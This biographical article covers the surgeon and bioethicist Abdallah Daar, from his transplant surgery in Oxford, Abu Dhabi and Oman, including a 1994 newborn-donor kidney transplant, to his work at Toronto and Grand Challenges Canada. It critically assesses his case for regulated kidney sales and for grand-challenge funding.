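# Abdallah Daar: Surgeon, Bioethicist and African Union Adviser on Emerging Technologies

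## Medical training and transplant surgery in England and the Gulf

Abdallah Daar is a Tanzanian-born transplant surgeon and bioethicist, now professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He entered medical school at Makerere University in Uganda in 1968, fled the country in 1972 and finished his degree in London. He then trained in surgery at Oxford, earned a doctorate there and joined the faculty. In about 1985 he moved to Abu Dhabi, and in 1988 to Oman, where he became the first professor of surgery at Sultan Qaboos University. He split a sabbatical in 1999 between Stanford and Toronto, and became a professor at Toronto at the beginning of 2001. In 2010 he helped found Grand Challenges Canada, which funds health projects in poorer countries, and in 2016 he joined the African Union's expert panel on emerging technologies (APET). Canada made him an Officer of the Order of Canada in 2017,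 and his memoir came out in 2018.

### From Dar es Salaam to Oxford

The fullest source for Daar's early career is his own account in Makerere University Alumni Group 2020's *MU Alumni Group 2020 History Book* (2022), a collection by former students for the university's centenary. He was born and grew up in Dar es Salaam and went to high school in Iringa, in the southern highlands. The Tanzanian government then chose him to study medicine at Makerere, at the time the only medical school serving Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. His faculty profile at Toronto's Dalla Lana School of Public Health, *Abdallah S. Daar*, lists an entrance scholarship for 1968 and an award for academic achievement the following year. Daar singles out two of his teachers, the head of surgery, Ian MacAdam, and the head of pathology, Raphael Owor. Owor taught so well that Daar still often thinks of surgery as "applied pathology".

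He did not finish the five-year course. In 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. Daar had another reason to fear for his safety, because Tanzania's president supported the man Amin had overthrown. He left near the end of the 90 days, first for Nairobi and then for London. Sultan Karim, then Makerere's head of pharmacology, recalls in the same book that 72 medical students lost their places and that the school relocated all of them after personal visits to medical schools in Britain, Canada, the United States and Australia. Daar completed his degree at St Thomas's Hospital Medical School.

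No source shows him holding a medical post in East Africa, then or later. He writes that Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda had been investing in students like him, and that the expulsion denied many of them the chance to give something back.

After an internship in Portsmouth, Daar was, by his own account, professor of anatomy in Houston, Texas, for a time. That would be a surprising title for someone so recently qualified, and Houston does not appear in his institutional profiles. At Oxford he qualified in both surgery and internal medicine, completed a fellowship in organ transplantation and wrote his doctorate. His mentor was the transplant surgeon Sir Peter Morris. None of the profiles dates the doctorate, but the Dalla Lana School of Public Health lists a training fellowship from Britain's Medical Research Council for 1980 to 1983, so he may have worked on it then. He stayed on for several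 years as a clinical lecturer in the Nuffield Department of Surgery, a post he equates with a North American assistant professorship.

Daar's doctorate was in transplant immunology, the study of why the body attacks an organ from another person and how to prevent it. Nearly every cell carries a set of surface proteins that differs from person to person. White blood cells called T cells react to a foreign set much as they react to an infected cell, and destroy the tissue that carries it, a process called rejection. Laboratories can reduce the risk by typing the tissues of donor and recipient to find a close match. Doctors can also give drugs that dampen the immune response, but these make the patient more prone to infection and some cancers. A few of the profiles also list "immunogenetics", the genetics behind these surface proteins, as a subject of Daar's thesis.

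### Abu Dhabi and Muscat

Daar was still at Oxford when someone telephoned him, "out of the blue" as he puts it, and asked him to set up a kidney transplant programme in the United Arab Emirates and to help establish a medical school. He had long wanted to work in a developing country and accepted.

According to an interview with Daar in Gulf News' *Year of the 50th*, he was on the team that carried out a kidney transplant at Mafraq Hospital, outside Abu Dhabi city, in 1985. He told the paper that the main difficulty was doing everything for the first time, including writing the protocols and training the doctors and nurses. The colleagues he names include the surgeon Ibrahim Husain, the kidney specialist Avinash Pingle and a nurse, Sister Myrna, who had some transplant experience from Kuwait. Khaleej Times' *The first ever organ transplant in Dubai* also dates kidney transplants in the Emirates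 back to 1985 but credits them to Sheikh Khalifa Medical City, so the year seems slightly more certain than the hospital.

During his three years there, he sat on the founding committee of the country's first medical school and, by his own account, established its first biomedical research centre. *Professor Abdallah Daar*, a profile from the King Faisal Specialist Hospital and Research Centre in Saudi Arabia, gives the biomedical centre's name as the Emirates Institute for Medical Research.

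He was then recruited to Oman, again to help set up a medical school. In 1988 he became its first chair of surgery, with a department to build, and he also headed the research laboratories, according to *AbdAllah Daar*, a 2006 note on the website of the journal *Genomics, Society and Policy*. The university's college of medicine named him its best teacher for 1989/1990, and in 1993 he presided over the first international congress on transplantation in developing countries, in Singapore.

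Oman's transplant service was also new. It had begun slowly in 1989 with kidneys from living adult donors, and only occasionally used kidneys from deceased donors. Nobody on the team had transplanted a kidney into a child. But the service had its own immunology and tissue-typing laboratory, which few countries in the region could match at the time.

### The operation of 7 November 1994

The operation for which Daar is best known took place in that setting. *The World's Youngest Cadaveric Kidney Transplant* (Daar and Al Lawati, 2016) is the only full account of it ("cadaveric" is an older term for "from a deceased donor"). Daar's co-author, Nabil Mohsin Al Lawati, was the kidney specialist who treated the recipient before the operation and for the two decades after it.

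The donor was a boy born in Muscat at about 33 weeks. He had almost no muscle tone and could not breathe without a ventilator. A scan suggested that he had no corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. The head of intensive care told his parents that he was unlikely to survive. His mother asked the doctors to use his kidneys, ideally for an Omani baby.

Their candidate was a 17-month-old boy with Denys-Drash syndrome, a rare genetic disorder that destroys the kidneys early in life and often causes tumours in them. Clots had blocked several of the blood vessels used for dialysis, and dialysis through the abdomen had led to repeated infections. Daar and Al Lawati estimated that he would not live more than another six months without a transplant.

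That estimate was the main reason to operate, because the odds of success were poor. Kidneys keep developing until about the 38th week of pregnancy, and these were only 3 to 3.5 centimetres long. The donor weighed 2.2 kilograms and had received an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Transplants elsewhere had gone badly when the donor was under four or the recipient under five. In the few earlier transplants from newborns, the grafts had failed for technical reasons, such as twisted or kinked vessels cutting off the blood supply.

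The team also had to decide how to establish that the donor was dead. Surgeons work under the "dead donor rule", which allows them to take organs only from someone who has already died. Doctors had declared most deceased donors at the time brain-dead while a ventilator kept their hearts beating and their organs supplied with blood. In 1994 there were no widely accepted tests of brain death for so young a baby. Oman also had no law on transplants, and Muslim legal experts in the region had accepted brain death in adults, though not universally.

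In the operating theatre, the anaesthetist switched off the ventilator. The doctors waited five minutes after the heart stopped, and then Daar asked colleagues to try to resuscitate the baby. He removed the kidneys only after repeated attempts had failed. Daar and Al Lawati concede that the resuscitation attempts were technically unnecessary. The attempts were meant to show the staff and students in the room, most of whom had never seen a deceased donation, that the donor was dead.

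This caution took time. A kidney deteriorates quickly when it is warm and has no blood supply, and these kidneys were in that state for about 70 minutes. The average was about ten minutes in a recent Chinese series of transplants from newborns and young infants, although the two teams may not have measured the same interval.

Daar removed both of the donor's kidneys *en bloc*, meaning together and still attached to a length of the aorta and vena cava, the body's main artery and vein. This let him sew these larger vessels to those in the recipient's pelvis, working under magnification, instead of joining two sets of tiny renal vessels one by one. To stop the graft from twisting, he stitched the two kidneys to each other and then fixed them high in the abdomen, to the underside of the gall bladder. He also removed the boy's appendix to prevent appendicitis from causing complications later.

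At first one kidney made no urine and the other made only a trace. A biopsy during the operation showed immature tissue but no dead tissue. The boy needed intermittent dialysis for about a week. Seven months later the surgeons removed his own diseased kidneys, which had not yet developed tumours. Scans over the years showed the transplanted kidneys growing with him, one always smaller than the other. He attended an ordinary school and completed his schooling there. When Daar and Al Lawati wrote, almost 22 years on, he was in good health without dialysis. A blood marker of kidney function had begun to worsen in the previous year, and they expected he might one day need another kidney, probably from a sibling.

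This is a single case, written up two decades later by the two doctors responsible for it. A post-mortem examination found that the donor's corpus callosum was thin but present, and the doctors still do not know why he could not breathe. They also give his age inconsistently, as nine days on 5 November and ten days on 7 November. The outcome is much harder to doubt, because it is clear whether a patient needs dialysis.

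### The "youngest" transplant

Nearly every profile of Daar credits him with a world record, which is for the youngest kidney donor. Several shorten it to "the youngest kidney transplant", which could suggest that the patient was the youngest. Daar and Al Lawati base the claim on the worldwide transplant records that Paul Terasaki's laboratory kept at the University of California, Los Angeles, citing the 1996 volume. They rank their recipient as the second youngest to have received a kidney from a deceased donor.

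In 2016 Daar and Al Lawati wrote that the record still held, and in 2022 Daar repeated that it "stands to this day". The medical literature does not support this. *Kidney Transplantation From a 5-Day-Old Donor With a Single Functioning Kidney* (2020) reports that surgeons in Manchester gave a 43-year-old woman the kidneys of a baby half the age of Daar's donor, and it cites an earlier transplant from a one-day-old donor. *En-Bloc Kidney Transplantation From Extremely Low-Weight ... Pediatric Donors* (2025), by Zeng, Xia and colleagues, describes a Chinese series of 42 donors aged 4 to 120 days, the lightest of whom weighed 0.9 kilograms. That series began in September 2014, so a younger donor may have broken the record before Daar and Al Lawati published in 2016.

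The claim probably fails even if age is counted from conception. By that count Daar's donor, born at 33 weeks, was younger than the Manchester baby, who weighed 4 kilograms and was presumably born near term. But Shanghai Jiao Tong University has announced two transplants from girls born at 29 weeks, the first in August 2021, and calls these donors the youngest reported in the world. They would have had to live for more than five weeks to be older than Daar's donor, which is unlikely because they weighed only 1.07 and 1.17 kilograms.

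Daar's case still seems unusual because the donor was a premature newborn, the recipient was himself a baby, and the kidneys lasted so long. The Manchester and Shanghai patients were all adults, and the longest follow-up in the Chinese series is under nine years. Zeng and colleagues prefer adult recipients on ethical grounds, because they think children should get kidneys with better prospects. Ten of the 42 grafts in their series failed within a year, six of them because of clots, though every recipient survived. Daar's patient had no better kidney available and little time to wait for one.

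### The profiles and the memoir

Apart from the Makerere account and the 2016 article, the record of Daar's medical career consists mostly of short institutional profiles copied from one another. The 2006 journal note and his Toronto faculty's page have nearly the same sentence about a lecturer at Oxford who went to the Middle East to help start two medical schools. Bibliotheca Alexandrina's *Abdallah Daar*, a speaker's biography from the Egyptian library, omits the lectureship but mentions the two medical schools and shares much of the other wording. The profiles' agreement is weak evidence, since all of them probably go back to a text that Daar supplied.

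The accounts usually differ because some are shortened. The journal note and the Egyptian biography mention only the London medical school and omit Uganda. Several give his time in the Omani chair as "a decade", although 1988 to the start of 2001 is nearer twelve years, one of them on sabbatical. *Daar Abdallah Salim Said*, his entry at The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), lists his nationality as Omani. His profile at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) in South Africa, where he is a permanent visiting fellow, lists it as Canadian. These need not conflict, since people change nationality or hold more than one.

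Daar began his memoir, *Garment of Destiny*, at Stellenbosch in 2014 and launched it there in November 2018. STIAS's *One coat with many threads* (2018), a report of the launch, describes the book as chiefly about identity, with philosophical reflections and research worked into the life story, so it is a less obvious source on his medical career than one might expect. The author's note on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site gives the usual account of his career, from transplant surgery at Oxford to the Middle East.

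KFSHRC's profile of Daar dates his move to Canada to 2000, while the Dalla Lana School of Public Health and Bibliotheca Alexandrina give 2001. Daar writes that he returned to Oman after his sabbatical, received an offer from Toronto there and accepted the post at the beginning of 2001. His account and his employer's carry more weight than a hospital's profile, and 2000 may be the date of the offer. By then he was a bioethicist as well as a surgeon. He says he came to bioethics through the ethics of transplantation, and he had spent the sabbatical at a centre for biomedical ethics and in a law school.

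## Bioethics and the Toronto centre for global health

### Posts at the university and the hospital network

Daar was a professor of public health sciences at the University of Toronto, with a cross-appointment in surgery. He also worked at the university's Joint Centre for Bioethics, where he directed the Program in Applied Ethics and Biotechnology. From 2001 to 2007 he was co-director of the Canadian Program on Genomics and Global Health. Genomics is the study of an organism's complete set of genes, and the programme's researchers looked at how poorer countries could use it to improve health. In 2004, Daar and four colleagues wrote a report on this subject for a task force of the United Nations Millennium Project.

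In January 2006 Genomics, Society and Policy also listed him as director of ethics and policy at Toronto's McLaughlin Centre for Molecular Medicine. Later profiles call him director of ethics and commercialization at the McLaughlin-Rotman Centre for Global Health, which afterwards became the Sandra Rotman Centre. None gives a start date. He had left that post by 1 July 2014, when he returned to the university's public health faculty, according to the Dalla Lana School of Public Health's *DLSPH Welcomes Drs. Abdallah Daar and Andrea Cortinois* (2014). The school put him in charge of its undergraduate global health teaching. He is now professor emeritus. The school's profile gives no date for the change and still lists jobs he left in 2014.

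The McLaughlin-Rotman Centre belonged to the University Health Network (UHN), a group of Toronto teaching hospitals, and had ties to the University of Toronto. Its director was Peter Singer, a physician and bioethicist (not the philosopher of the same name). *Meeting Grand Challenges*, a profile of Singer by the university's Temerty Faculty of Medicine, still describes him as head of the centre, under its later name.

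Daar probably did not formally found the centre. The 2014 notice lists him as a director, but uses "founding chair" and "foundation chair" for other posts. His publisher, Penguin Random House, also lists him as a director. Neither UHN's announcement nor the university's notices name the centre's founder or funders. The names suggest gifts from the McLaughlin and Rotman families, and Joseph Rotman chaired the board of Grand Challenges Canada, which the centre housed. Research grants presumably covered much of the rest. According to the 2014 notice, Daar led or shared in grants worth more than $50 million over about a decade, but the notice does not give the centre's share.

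### What "ethics and commercialization" meant

Judging by the publications that the Dalla Lana School of Public Health lists, the title covered two kinds of research, one of which was about business. Daar and his colleagues wrote a case study of A to Z Textiles, Africa's largest maker of long-lasting insecticide-treated bednets, and an article on "stagnant" health technologies in Africa. They studied how companies manufactured products such as bednets and diagnostic tests and got them to the people who needed them, because the products help nobody until that happens.

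Other work was about whether people had reason to trust such ventures. One project carried out "social audits" of partnerships between public bodies and private companies in agricultural biotechnology. A social audit checks an organisation's conduct against its social aims, usually by asking the people it affects. Crops developed with a company's help raise questions of this kind, such as who will own the seed and whether farmers want it. Obidimma Ezezika, Daar, Singer and two colleagues published their model for these audits in 2009, intending it to account for the "ethical, social, cultural, and commercialization issues" named in the paper's title. Members of the group also wrote about conflicts of interest in public-private partnerships.

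The centre studied the ethics of bringing products to market while also wanting more products to reach the market, which created a tension. Daar does not seem to have thought the two aims conflicted, and he took a similar view of a much more contentious trade.

### The case for paying kidney donors

Daar's own ethical position is easiest to trace on payment for kidneys, the subject of two papers he published in 1998. The subtitle of his *Paid organ donation*, "the grey basket concept", suggests that he saw a grey area between a gift and a sale. *The case for allowing kidney sales* (Radcliffe-Richards, Daar and colleagues, 1998) argued that the law should permit living people to sell a kidney. The philosopher Janet Radcliffe-Richards was the first author of this joint paper for the International Forum for Transplant Ethics.

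Their argument starts with patients, who need more kidneys than are available and for whom dialysis is a poor substitute for a transplant. Most people who would sell a kidney would never give one away, in life or after death, so a ban deprives patients of kidneys they could otherwise have had. Anyone who defends the ban must therefore justify that loss, and disgust at the idea of a sale is not a good enough reason.

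The most common argument for banning kidney sales is that buyers exploit the poor. Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues reply that a ban leaves sellers as poor as before and takes away what they had judged to be their best option, and that the real remedy is to end their poverty. They add that removing a kidney is not very risky, that the operation is the same whether or not the donor is paid, and that nobody stops the rich from taking up dangerous sports. They also think a trade in something people badly need leaves much more room for exploitation when it is illegal. Accounts of the black market give this last point some support. *Justified compensation or organ selling?* describes sellers who get between $1,000 and $30,000 without a written contract, and so have no recourse if the buyer fails to pay.

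The step about options is the weakest. Poor families also send children out to work because they see nothing better, and few people conclude that child labour should be legal. The comparison is imperfect because children, unlike adults, cannot consent, but it shows that governments do sometimes remove an option from people who have few. A ban could also protect people who expect too much from selling a kidney, and who may soon spend the money and be in debt again with one kidney. Most of the evidence on how often that happens comes from Iran.

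### Iran as the example

Iran has had a legal system of paid kidney donation since 1988. Daar presented it as a model in "The case for a regulated system of living kidney sales", which he published in *Nature Clinical Practice Nephrology* in 2006. The journal had published the opposing case, by Vivekanand Jha and K. S. Chugh, earlier that year.

According to ScienceBlog's *Regulating Living Kidney Sales*, a short summary of the article, Daar argued that failing to regulate sales may do more harm than good. In most of the world, only people with money can get a paid transplant. In Iran, a government-sponsored agency pays the donor, and according to the summary, this system has completely eliminated the waiting list. Daar also noted that Iranian transplant surgeons, "who would have been ostracized a few years ago", were now getting invitations to major conferences.

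As safeguards, the state oversees the payment and commercial middlemen have no part in it. Iran also requires buyer and seller to be of the same nationality, which keeps out foreign patients looking to buy a kidney. But private money plays a larger part in the system than the summary implies. *The Regulated Market for Kidneys in Iran* describes a system in which the recipient pays the donor, and the government adds a further sum and other benefits. Recipients can also pay more than the official price, which gives richer patients an advantage.

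The claim about the waiting list is probably wrong. The Transplantation Society's *Incentives, kidney donation, and the myth of the Iranian waiting list* traces it mostly to a 2002 article by the Iranian kidney specialist Ahad Ghods, whose later work Daar cites. Ghods and a co-author wrote in 2006 that the list had disappeared quickly mainly because few patients were on it, since many people in villages and small towns were never diagnosed with kidney failure. Iranian specialists reported in 2014 that the country had a waiting list, which they expected to grow. The Transplantation Society campaigns against payment, but its evidence here comes largely from Iranian sources, including defenders of the system.

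The evidence on what happens to sellers is also unfavourable, though thinner. In The American Scholar's *Kidneys for Sale*, the bioethicist Julian Koplin draws on research by the Iranian urologist Javaad Zargooshi to argue that sellers end up financially worse off in the long run because they find it harder to get or keep work. Some cannot afford follow-up care, or avoid it because they do not want to reveal the sale. *A fair exchange* (2023), which argues for compensating living donors in England, cites a study of 60 Iranian donors in which 78% were satisfied and 22% had regrets. Both findings can be true, since people can be glad to have helped someone and still end up poorer. In the same study, one donor had high blood pressure and two had heart disease, which points to poor screening. *A fair exchange* does not recommend copying Iran's system.

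All of this makes Iran a poor example to cite in support of a well-regulated trade, and Daar's 2006 article relied heavily on Iran. But it does not refute the 1998 argument for such a trade.

### Harm to unpaid donation

Opponents also fear that paying for kidneys discourages people from donating them. The 1998 paper's answer is that most sellers would never have donated for nothing, but this does not account for the patient's relatives. A brother or wife may decide not to give a kidney if the family can buy one from a stranger.

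Zargooshi thinks this happened in Iran. Psychologie Aktuell's *Renal Transplantation* quotes him as reporting that the paid programme eliminated donation by relatives and other unpaid donors and kept the country from setting up a deceased-donor programme. The 2006 figures fit much of his account. Of 1,858 kidney transplants, about 75% came from living strangers, 12% from people with an emotional tie to the patient and 13% from deceased donors.

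He was wrong about deceased donors, at least in the long run. Iran's parliament passed a law on brain death and transplantation in 2000, and by the time of Moeindarbari and Feizi's *Kidneys for Sale: Empirical Evidence From Iran* (2022), more than half of transplants used organs from deceased donors. A paid market can evidently exist alongside a growing deceased-donor programme. It is harder to tell whether relatives would have given more without the market.

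Daar had seen the problem in Oman. *Deceased donor renal transplantation and the disruptive effect of commercial transplants* (Mohsin, Al-Busaidy and colleagues, 2014), which he co-wrote, reports only 13 transplants from deceased donors in the programme's first nine years. Despite the title, the abstract puts most weight on shortages of money and trained transplant coordinators. Omani patients probably bought most of the commercial transplants abroad. If so, the paper is consistent with his case for regulation. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that paid kidneys simply add to the supply.

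### The Declaration of Istanbul and the 2012 proposal

In 2008 the Transplantation Society and the International Society of Nephrology brought doctors, officials and ethicists together in Istanbul to agree on a position. *The Declaration of Istanbul on Organ Trafficking and Transplant Tourism* (2008) calls for a ban on "transplant commercialism", which it defines as treating an organ as a commodity, including by buying or selling it. The stated reason is that the trade targets poor and vulnerable donors and so "leads inexorably to inequity and injustice".

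This definition does not allow the system Daar wanted, because it covers sales through a state agency as well as those through a broker. Moeindarbari and Feizi maintain that Iran's system complies with the Declaration because it excludes foreigners and protects donors by law, but this is hard to reconcile with the text. The Declaration does allow donors to be repaid for documented costs, including lost income, and calls for them to have insurance and long-term care. The two sides therefore agree on much of what a donor should receive, but disagree about whether a donor may profit.

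Daar was on the Transplantation Society's ethics committee in January 2006, but he did not attend the summit, which had 152 participants. Its organisers wrote that they had chosen whom to invite without polling anyone's opinions. They also described the Declaration as the participants' consensus, which may overstate the agreement. At least five participants, including Ghods and the American surgeon Arthur Matas, later publicly supported a proposal to pay donors.

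In *Incentives for organ donation* (2012), Matas, Satel and colleagues set aside the question of principle and asked whether incentives would do more good than harm. Daar also signed the paper, which is the closest thing to a reply from him, as he does not seem to have answered the Declaration separately. It proposed standards for an acceptable system, based on protection for donor and recipient, regulation, oversight and transparency. The group believed that paid donors under such standards would come to no more harm than unpaid donors do now, but conceded that the matter could not be settled without trials.

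That position is more cautious than the one Daar took in 2006, and better, because it does not depend on Iran's record. But a trial needs a government willing to suspend its ban on payment, and *Public Opinions on Removing Disincentives and Introducing Incentives for Organ Donation* (2024) notes that payment remains illegal in most countries. The shortage also remains, with about 42,000 people in the European Union waiting for a kidney in 2022.

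### International committees and the Avicenna Prize

Daar's advisory work went beyond transplantation. He served for many years on the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organization, an international association of genome scientists, and joined UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee in 2008. His personal part in either committee's statements is unclear, but he and Jean-François Mattei wrote draft guiding principles on medical genetics and biotechnology for the World Health Organization.

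UNESCO gave him its Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science in 2005. The first winner, a year earlier, was Margaret Somerville of McGill University in Montreal. Bioethics Today's *Abdallah S. Daar, Laureate of the Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science* attributes the choice to the range of his publications, from living-donor transplants to stem cells, genomics and xenotransplantation (transplanting animal organs into people), and to the depth in which he dealt with questions where science and society meet. The announcement mentions no particular paper or argument, so it did not endorse his views on kidney sales.

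Iran had proposed and funded the prize, according to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *The Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science* (2005). The winner received $10,000, a gold medal and a week's academic visit to the country. There is no good evidence of a connection between the prize and Daar's article in praise of Iran's kidney programme, published a year later. He had argued for legal sales seven years before the prize, and the jury that recommended him was made up of three members of UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science, none of them Iranian.

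Wagdy Sawahel, who reported the award for the news site SciDev.Net, wrote that Daar thought the first step in promoting ethics in science in developing countries was to encourage more science and technology that met local needs.

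## Grand Challenges Canada and the ranking of global health problems

From the early 2000s, Daar worked on one method of setting health priorities, in which experts were asked to name the obstacles whose removal would most improve people's health.

The model came from mathematics, where David Hilbert had listed 23 unsolved problems a century earlier. In 2003 the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation named 14 "Grand Challenges in Global Health", and it and its partners then spent more than US$450 million on 44 research teams. Daar and Peter Singer supervised the sorting of submitted ideas, according to Grand Challenges Canada's *The Grand Challenges Approach* (2011). Singer and the consultant David Brook wrote the paper, and Daar revised it.

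### The 2007 Delphi study

Daar then led a similar exercise for chronic non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, stroke, diabetes and most cancers. His team used a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in several rounds. The organisers usually begin with an open question, then merge overlapping answers into a list and send it back to the experts to rate. The experts see the group's ratings and can revise their own, and the rounds continue until the ranking settles. Because the experts answer separately, a senior professor has less power to sway the others than in a meeting.

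Daar, Singer and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in November 2007 as "Grand challenges in chronic non-communicable diseases". The process took two years and drew on 155 people around the world, according to the journalist Priya Shetty, who interviewed Daar for SciDev.Net. It began with 1,854 ideas and ended with 20 challenges under six goals, which included raising public awareness, improving economic, legal and environmental policies, and modifying risk factors.

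In Time's *Top 20 Global Health Priorities*, Daar called the list "a road-map". He and his co-authors estimated that chronic diseases would kill about 388 million people over the next ten years, 80% of them in the developing world. They also estimated that concerted action could prevent at least 36 million premature deaths by 2015, or about 9% of the projected total.

A Delphi study shows what a panel agrees on, which may not be what would do the most good. The result depends on whom the organisers invite and how they reduce hundreds of ideas to a list short enough to rate. Publishing a list also doesn't fund the work it proposes. Center for Global Development's *The Newest Grand Challenge* (2007) called this list "a kind of reverse Grand Challenge", because the scientists had said what needed doing and hoped somebody would fund it.

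### The Global Alliance for Chronic Diseases

Six of the world's leading health research agencies responded by forming the Global Alliance for Chronic Diseases (GACD), which they launched in Seattle in June 2009. Daar was its first chair. In November 2011 the alliance named Susan Shurin of the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute as his successor, according to the *Fact Sheet on Global Alliance for Chronic Diseases*.

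GACD traces its origin to the *Nature* article. Its member agencies have funded more than 184 research projects since 2009, mostly on how to make proven treatments work in different settings. The alliance is the clearest result of the 2007 study, although the agencies might have paid for some of this research anyway.

GACD also helped lead a second Delphi study, on mental health, with the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Wellcome Trust. *Global Mental Health*, a review of the field, describes how more than 400 experts settled on 25 challenges. The experts ranked these by how much each could reduce disease and improve equity, how soon it would have an effect and how feasible it was. The top five were about getting proven care to patients and training health workers to provide it, neither of which requires a new drug or device.

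Daar and Singer continued to use the grand challenges format. STIAS lists a 2018 *Nature* article on grand challenges in humanitarian aid, which they wrote with two others. The African Union panel that Daar joined in 2016 ranks technologies instead of obstacles.

### A fund and an organisation to run it

Canada's government announced a Development Innovation Fund in its 2008 budget and pledged $225 million over five years (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless stated otherwise). It had no suitable independent organisation to run the fund, so it backed a new one, Grand Challenges Canada. The finance minister, Jim Flaherty, launched it on 3 May 2010, according to Grand Challenges Canada's *Biennial Report May 2010 to March 2012* (2012). The organisation dates from 2010, although some accounts have Singer as chief executive from 2008, the year of the budget.

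Research Money's *New fund boosts Canada's efforts to align S&T with international development* (2010) describes it as operating at arm's length from government. Singer directed Toronto's Joint Centre for Bioethics from 1996 to 2006, led Grand Challenges Canada until 2018, and later advised the head of the World Health Organization.

Daar sat on the board of Grand Challenges Canada, chaired its international scientific advisory board and, by January 2011, was its chief science and ethics officer. If he held all three positions at once, he was both a manager and one of the directors overseeing management. The organization's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2026) calls Singer the founder and lists him as a non-voting board member, but Daar is no longer on the board.

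### How projects get money

In its first years, Grand Challenges Canada ran the competitions and oversaw the projects, while the Canadian Institutes of Health Research reviewed the applications. The International Development Research Centre, a state-owned body, passed on the money and answered to the government for it.

The organisation chooses a problem before it opens a competition, and its 2011 criteria included the burden of disease, how tractable the problem was and how much others were already spending on it. They also included Canadian expertise and "branding and niche", which have little to do with patients' needs but might matter to a government that wants credit for its aid. The first competition was for diagnostic tests that give a result where the patient is treated.

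Grand Challenges Canada funds projects in stages. A small seed grant pays for a test of the idea, and a project with good results can then get a further grant, a loan or an investment in shares to expand. KA Imaging, a company in Waterloo, Ontario, received $100,000 in 2012 to build a prototype of a portable X-ray machine for diagnosing tuberculosis. In 2016 it got a $1 million loan, convertible into shares, for regulatory approval and market testing. Grand Challenges Canada reports that the machine has since produced more than 35,000 scans, a figure that reflects its use in clinics but doesn't measure how much patients have benefited.

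### The Friendship Bench

The evidence is better for a project in Zimbabwe that the psychiatrist Dixon Chibanda founded in 2006. Its lay health workers, known as "grandmothers", sit with patients on a wooden bench on clinic grounds. They offer up to six 45-minute sessions of problem-solving therapy, which teaches people to deal with stressful problems step by step. When the results of its main trial came out, Zimbabwe had ten psychiatrists for 15 million people.

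Grand Challenges Canada paid for that trial with a 2012 grant. Grand Challenges' *The Friendship Bench Program* lists the grant as $830,714, while King's College London's *'Friendship Bench'* gives US$852,000. The two amounts are about the same, since the Canadian and US dollars were close to parity that year.

The researchers randomly assigned 24 clinics in Harare to offer the bench or continue with standard care, with 12 in each group. More than 550 adults with depression or anxiety took part. London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *'Friendship Bench' therapy significantly reduced anxiety and depression in Zimbabwe* reports that after six months, 14% of the patients offered the bench had symptoms of depression, compared with 50% of the others. The figures were 12% and 48% for anxiety, and 2% and 12% for suicidal thoughts.

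These are very large effects. Before the full results came out, Grand Challenges Canada's *Site Visit* gave the depression figures as less than 10% and roughly a third, so the size of the gap may depend on the measure. The researchers did not follow patients beyond six months, and few were men. Patients also reported their own symptoms and knew what treatment they had received.

Another $1 million from Grand Challenges Canada helped take the programme to 72 clinics in three cities. According to GACD's *The Friendship Bench*, researchers who visited 36 clinics after the expansion found poor records and few clients, and some health workers were giving advice instead of helping patients solve their own problems. Smaller clinics did better. The programme went nationwide in 2022 with the health ministry, and GACD reports that 775,680 clients have had access to support since then.

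Happier Lives Institute's *Friendship Bench comprehensive summary* (2025), an assessment for donors, estimates that the programme costs US$16.50 per person treated and ranks it among the most cost-effective charities the institute has studied in depth. It rates the evidence only "low to moderate", partly because two of the four relevant trials had a high risk of bias. It puts the programme's funding gap for 2025 and 2026 at US$3.6 million. A €250,000 prize from the King Baudouin Foundation, which *From Zimbabwe To The World* (2026) announced in May 2026, covers only a small part of that gap.

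The Friendship Bench was already six years old when Grand Challenges Canada gave it a grant. The organization paid for a proper test and then for much of the first large expansion, at a total cost of less than $2 million.

### The bias towards technology

The main criticism of grand-challenge programmes is that they favour new technology over health systems and the social causes of disease. Several Canadian global health researchers made this case against Grand Challenges Canada in the *Canadian Journal of Public Health* in 2011, and HealthBridge's *Challenges* quotes their argument. Roughly 8 million children under five were dying each year, they argued, and new vaccines, drugs or devices might help with 1 to 2 million of those deaths. Affordable remedies already existed for the other 6 million, and some, such as sanitation, were more than a century old. Better infant feeding alone could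 prevent about a fifth of the deaths.

HealthBridge added that only two or three of the 19 most recently funded projects would help fill the gaps the researchers had named. *A grander challenge*, a 2011 paper about the health college at Makerere, Daar's old university, raises the same objection to the Gates Foundation's list, whose 14 challenges all involve discovering or developing technology.

The Gates programme had defined a grand challenge as a scientific or technological innovation that would remove a barrier. In 2007 Daar and his colleagues defined it as the barrier itself, so a bad law or a shortage of nurses could equally qualify. *The Grandest Challenge*, the book he wrote with Singer, is subtitled "Taking Life-Saving Science from Lab to Village", which is largely a problem of delivery. Singer and Brook argued more fully in the 2011 paper that a technology will not reach many people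 without social and business innovation, such as low-cost production, distribution and stronger health services. They called the combination "Integrated Innovation".

This still starts from the new technology, whereas the critics wanted more work on existing remedies. The Friendship Bench meets their objection better, because it relies on talking therapy and health workers the clinics already had. The response to the critics is weakest on social causes, because a competition for individual projects is poorly suited to reducing poverty, even if it picks the winners well.

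### What the evaluators found

Adams, Guimaraes and colleagues (2015) evaluated the fund's first five years for the Canadian government in *Development Innovation Fund* and concluded that it had provided value for money. They estimated that its projects had saved about 8,689 lives, with a range of 209 to 16,415. If the whole $225 million had been spent by then, each life saved would have cost about $26,000, with a range of $14,000 to more than $1 million. This calculation leaves out any later results and other benefits, such as the 160,000 lives they thought the projects had improved.

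The range is so wide partly because Grand Challenges Canada kept poor records. Adams and colleagues wanted an audit trail from raw data to published claims, and warned that the existing approach invited scepticism even about genuine results. They also found too little scientific oversight once projects were under way. The scientific advisory board had begun to work through subcommittees, which weakened its leadership. Daar had chaired that board, but he returned to his university faculty in 2014, and it is unclear how much of this happened under him.

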